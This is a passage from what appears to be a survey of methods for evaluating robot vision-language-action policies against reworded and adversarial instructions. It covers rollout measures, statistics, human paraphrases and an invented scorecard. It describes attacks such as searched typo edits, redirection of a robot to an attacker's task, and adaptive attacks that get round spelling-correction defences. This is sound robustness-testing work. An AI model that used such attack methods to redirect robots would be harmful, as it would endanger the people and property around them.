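The benchmark's headline attack success rate of 64% averages the robot-arm results with those of a driving system, for which an attack succeeds if the predicted route gets worse by more than a set amount. For two of OpenVLA's rates on a picture-selection task, the table prints 68% and 60%, but applying the paper's formula to the listed success rates gives 56% and 32%. With those two rates corrected and the driving system excluded, the average is about 65%, close to the headline rate, but individual rates range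 from 32% to 87%.

A better test would record whether the robot stayed away from every object, completed the original task, completed another task, or started something and failed. It should include edits of the same size that leave the instruction feasible, because otherwise a policy that freezes at any unfamiliar sentence would look cautious. Most VLA policies output only movements and can't answer a user, so evaluators should report whether another part of the system can refuse an instruction or ask about it.

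### What to record in each rollout

| Measure | What it detects | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Action-chunk distance | A changed prediction for one image | A large change may be harmless |
| Success on the requested task | Failure to do what the user wanted | Stalling and doing another task look the same |
| Completion of another task | Redirection, or confusion between tasks | Each task needs its own success condition |
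| Length of successful rollouts | Hesitation and detours | Leaves out every failure |
| Collisions and force | Physical risk | Depends on the simulator and the thresholds |

Comparing actions requires no rollouts, but it predicts success poorly. Watts and Cui used gripper error as a substitute for rollouts, and across 434 pairs of task and phrase its within-task correlation with measured success was only r = 0.54. A linear prediction from gripper error therefore accounts for about 29% of the variation in success. Gripper error can help choose which phrases to test, but rollouts are still needed to measure how those phrases affect success.

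Rollout length can make a useless warning signal look good, because only failed rollouts run to the time limit. In one set of experiments by Li and colleagues, successful rollouts took a median of 13 queries and failed ones 28, and the number of queries alone separated the two groups perfectly. One signal, based on how much the policy's actions differed between paraphrases, ranked a failed rollout above a successful one 84% of the time when they scored complete rollouts, but 48% of the time, no better than chance, when they scored only the first five queries.

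An experimenter measuring detours should compare rollout lengths only for starting states in which the robot succeeds with both wordings. *VLA-RISK* partly does this for its image attacks. Misleading text in the image added about 21 steps on average to the OpenVLA rollouts that still succeeded.

An evaluation should count collisions, excessive force and joint-limit violations separately per time step, rather than combine them into a single total as Wu and colleagues do. It should also record peak force, to show whether any one contact was dangerous.

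A plain success rate also hides which paraphrases a policy handles. Kim and colleagues use PRIDE, their score weighted by each paraphrase's distance from the original, to calculate how much the plain success rate overstates robustness:

$$\text{overestimation}=\frac{\text{success rate}-\text{PRIDE}}{\text{success rate}}$$

For VLA-Adapter this is (46.3 − 36.1) / 46.3, or 22%, compared with 8.4% for π0.5.

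However, the weights measure the distance between sentences, not how often policies fail on them. Turning a command into a question while keeping the object's name gives an average distance of 0.31. Replacing the name with a common synonym gives only 0.11, although changed object names were the main cause of failure in the same study. A policy therefore gets little credit for handling some of the most damaging changes. Reporting a separate success rate for each type of change avoids this problem.

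Outside a simulator, someone has to judge whether the task succeeded, and one option is to have a vision-language model grade a video. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) found that such models can score the same robot movements differently when the task description is reworded. Models trained specifically to grade robots were more stable than general ones, but greater size alone did not ensure stability. A study that uses an automatic grader should therefore give it one fixed description of the task, whichever wording the robot received. Otherwise, a paraphrase could appear to harm the robot's performance when it only changed the grader's score.

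### Average and worst case

The average success rate over phrasings estimates what happens when a user picks one at random. A worst-case score estimates what happens when someone picks the most harmful one, and it depends heavily on how many were available. Suppose each phrasing fails with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of ten fails is

$$1-(1-0.1)^{10}\approx 0.65$$

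With 50 phrasings it is over 99%, even though the policy is the same. A worst-case score therefore means little without the number of phrasings tried, policy queries and complete rollouts.

Real phrasings don't fail independently, since two sentences that both say "hot plate" will often fail together. But the calculation still shows why the size of the search matters.

"Worst case" can also refer to two quantities. One is the share of starting states for which a search finds some damaging edit, possibly a different edit each time. Puthumanaillam and colleagues report this quantity for redirection in simulation. The other is the success rate of one fixed edit over many starting states, which is more relevant to an attacker who can't search again after the objects move.

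Picking the worst phrase also exaggerates how bad it is. If 20 phrases all have a true success rate of 90% and each is tested in ten rollouts, there is a 77% chance that at least one will score 70% or lower by luck. The remedy is to choose the phrase on one set of object layouts and measure it again on new ones, as Watts and Cui did for their best phrases.

An attack study also needs random edits as a control. Each searched edit should have a random counterpart that changes the same number of characters, uses the same kinds of change and passes the same checks of meaning. If searched edits lower success by 40 points and random ones by 30, most of the damage comes from changing the text at all, and the search adds only 10 points. The study should test both a single random edit, to estimate the effect of an ordinary typo, and the most damaging of as many random edits as the search tried, to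 show whether the search method does better than chance.

*LIBERO-MOR* (2026) shows why an attack and the random text it is compared with should be edited to the same degree. It tests policies at three levels of severity for each kind of disturbance. With typos, the success rate of GR00T N1.7 fell from 61.0% at the mildest level to 56.0% and then 42.5%. If a heavily misspelled attack is compared with lightly misspelled random text, the extra typos alone might therefore cause some of the damage attributed to the attack. With paraphrases, the success rate stayed nearly flat, at 61.5%, 62.0% and 61.0%, but these scores would have to be compared with the score on the unedited instruction to tell whether paraphrases are harmless.

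A label such as "severe" can mislead too. When *LIBERO-MOR* added distracting objects to the scene, the same policy's success rate rose from 72.0% to 81.5% as the labeled severity increased.

### How many rollouts are enough?

Each SABER result for one policy on one suite comes from only 15 rollouts. On LIBERO-Goal, three of the six policies succeeded in 8 of 15 attacked rollouts, or 53%, with a 95% interval of about 30% to 75%. The most robust policy succeeded 10 times and the least robust 5 times. If the two were equally robust, a gap at least that large would still appear about 14% of the time. The average drop in success across all six policies is more reliable than any ranking of them.

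With 250 rollouts, an observed success rate of 53% has a 95% interval of about 47% to 59%. More rollouts of the same few tasks remove only part of the uncertainty, because rollouts of one task tend to succeed or fail together. Li and colleagues found that one method raised OpenVLA-OFT's success on LIBERO-Goal by 3.6 points, with a 95% interval of 0.4 to 7.2. When they also accounted for the choice of tasks, the interval widened to −1.2 to 8.4, which includes zero.

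Starting both wordings from the same object positions makes a comparison more sensitive. Here is an invented example with 100 starting states:

| | Paraphrase succeeds | Paraphrase fails |
|---|---|---|
| Training instruction succeeds | 81 | 9 |
| Training instruction fails | 1 | 9 |

The success rates are 90% and 82%. If the two sets of rollouts were unrelated, a difference this large would arise by chance about 10% of the time. McNemar's test uses only the ten starting states where the outcomes differ. These split nine to one, and a split at least that uneven would arise about 2% of the time if wording made no difference. Li and colleagues also log a digital fingerprint of every starting state to verify the pairing.

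An evaluation should run its baseline at least twice, because identical runs can have different outcomes. When Li and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT twice from the same 500 starting states with the same instructions, 4% of the rollouts had different outcomes. They attribute this to low-precision arithmetic on a busy graphics card. With that much noise, they calculate that 500 paired rollouts can reliably detect a change of 2.6 points or more. Repeated runs of the original OpenVLA differed by 2.0 points on LIBERO-Spatial and by 5.0 points on LIBERO-Long, where they used only 100 rollouts. Wang and colleagues run every test three times with different random seeds.

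Testing many phrasings creates false discoveries. Watts and Cui compared 426 pairs of phrases for π0.5 at a significance threshold of 5%. They point out that about 21 pairs would pass even if phrasing had no effect. Holm's correction reduces this risk by requiring stronger evidence when there are more tests. With five tests, the smallest p-value must be below 0.01 (0.05 / 5), the next below 0.0125 (0.05 / 4), and so on until one fails.

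Statistical tests cannot detect a broken set-up. When Li and colleagues first ran the original OpenVLA on LIBERO-Spatial, it succeeded in only 6 of 20 rollouts (30%), compared with a published success rate of 84.7%. There was no error message, and the robot's movements looked plausible. The cause was a modified version of a software library, which OpenVLA-OFT requires. The modified version let each text token use information from later tokens, which the original OpenVLA had not been trained to do, and it had the same version number as the standard one. With the standard library, OpenVLA reached 85.6%. Reproducing a policy's published score before changing any wording is an easy way to catch such faults.

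### Who writes the phrasings, and who checks them?

Language models can write thousands of paraphrases, but they may not word requests as people do. Another risk, which Kim and colleagues mention, is that the paraphrases used to train a policy may overlap with those in the test set if language models wrote both. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, models from a single vendor wrote and judged all the paraphrases, including those withheld from training.

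A test set should include requests from people who, like the volunteers in the study by Watts and Cui, have never seen the official instruction. Keeping their spelling mistakes lets evaluators estimate how often accidental typos matter. People also combine several changes in one sentence, such as a synonym, a polite opening and an extra adverb. Kim and colleagues left many such combinations for later work.

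At least two people who haven't seen the results should then label each phrase "same task", "different task" or "unclear". They need to see the scene, because "the bottle" is clear only if the scene contains just one bottle. The main success rate should use only the phrases that everyone labels "same task", and a second rate should also include the disputed ones. If the two rates differ a lot, some of the apparent fragility may come from the test set.

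### Adaptive attacks and real arms

An evaluation should test a defence, such as spelling correction, against an attacker who knows about it. The attacker's search must run every candidate instruction through the complete system, including any cleaner, rewriter or verifier, with the same query budget as against the policy alone. The evaluation must also report how often the system succeeds with ordinary instructions, since a system that rejects every request would resist every attack.

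Simulation suits most of this work because it allows exact resets and many rollouts. Li and colleagues ran 40,440 rollouts in about 232 GPU-hours, or roughly 20 seconds of GPU time per rollout. A real arm can't repeat a starting position exactly, so the operator should mark where the objects go and mix the wordings in random order, so that a change in lighting or a slipped camera affects all of them. The person who scores the outcome shouldn't know which wording the robot received.

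Fifty trials per wording are enough to detect a large effect, such as a fall in success rate from 90% to 68%, but not a drop of a few percentage points. For a redirection attack, the scorer must also record how often the arm completed the attacker's task.

### A sample scorecard

Wang and colleagues report ordinary success, visual robustness, tolerance of paraphrases and running costs separately rather than as one score. The scorecard below applies the same idea to instruction wording.

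Every number in the table is invented. The imaginary policy attempts each of the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks from 25 starting states, which gives 250 rollouts per simulated row. The intervals are 95% Wilson intervals, which treat rollouts as independent.

| Test | Outcome counted | Result (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training instruction | Task completed | 96 | 93–98 |
| Human phrasings, ten per task | Task completed | 78 | 72–83 |
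| Worst of those ten, measured again on new layouts | Task completed | 60 | 54–66 |
| Another feasible task requested | New task completed | 82 | 77–86 |
| The same rollouts | Original task completed | 2 | 1–5 |
| Infeasible request | No object touched | 12 | 9–17 |
| One random edit of three characters | Task completed | 86 | 81–90 |
| Searched edit of three characters, on new layouts | Task completed | 44 | 38–50 |
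| Search repeated against a spelling corrector | Task completed | 68 | 62–73 |
| Real arm, training instruction, 50 trials | Task completed | 90 | 79–96 |
| Real arm, human phrasings, 50 trials | Task completed | 68 | 54–79 |

The notes below such a table would give the policy version, the number of candidates and rollouts in each search, how closely the people who checked the phrases agreed, and how much two runs of the baseline differed. They would also list collisions per time step and the extra length of successful rollouts.

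This imaginary policy clearly uses its instruction, since it usually switches to a newly requested task and almost never does the old one. Ordinary rewording lowers its score by 18 points on average, and the worst human phrasing lowers it by twice as much. A random typo lowers the score by 10 points and a searched typo lowers it by 52, so most of the attack's effect comes from choosing the right edit. Spelling correction helps, but the score still drops a lot when the attacker adapts to it. Someone buying a kitchen robot would care most about the human phrasings and the infeasible requests, while the searched edits matter more for a robot that takes commands from software its owner doesn't control.
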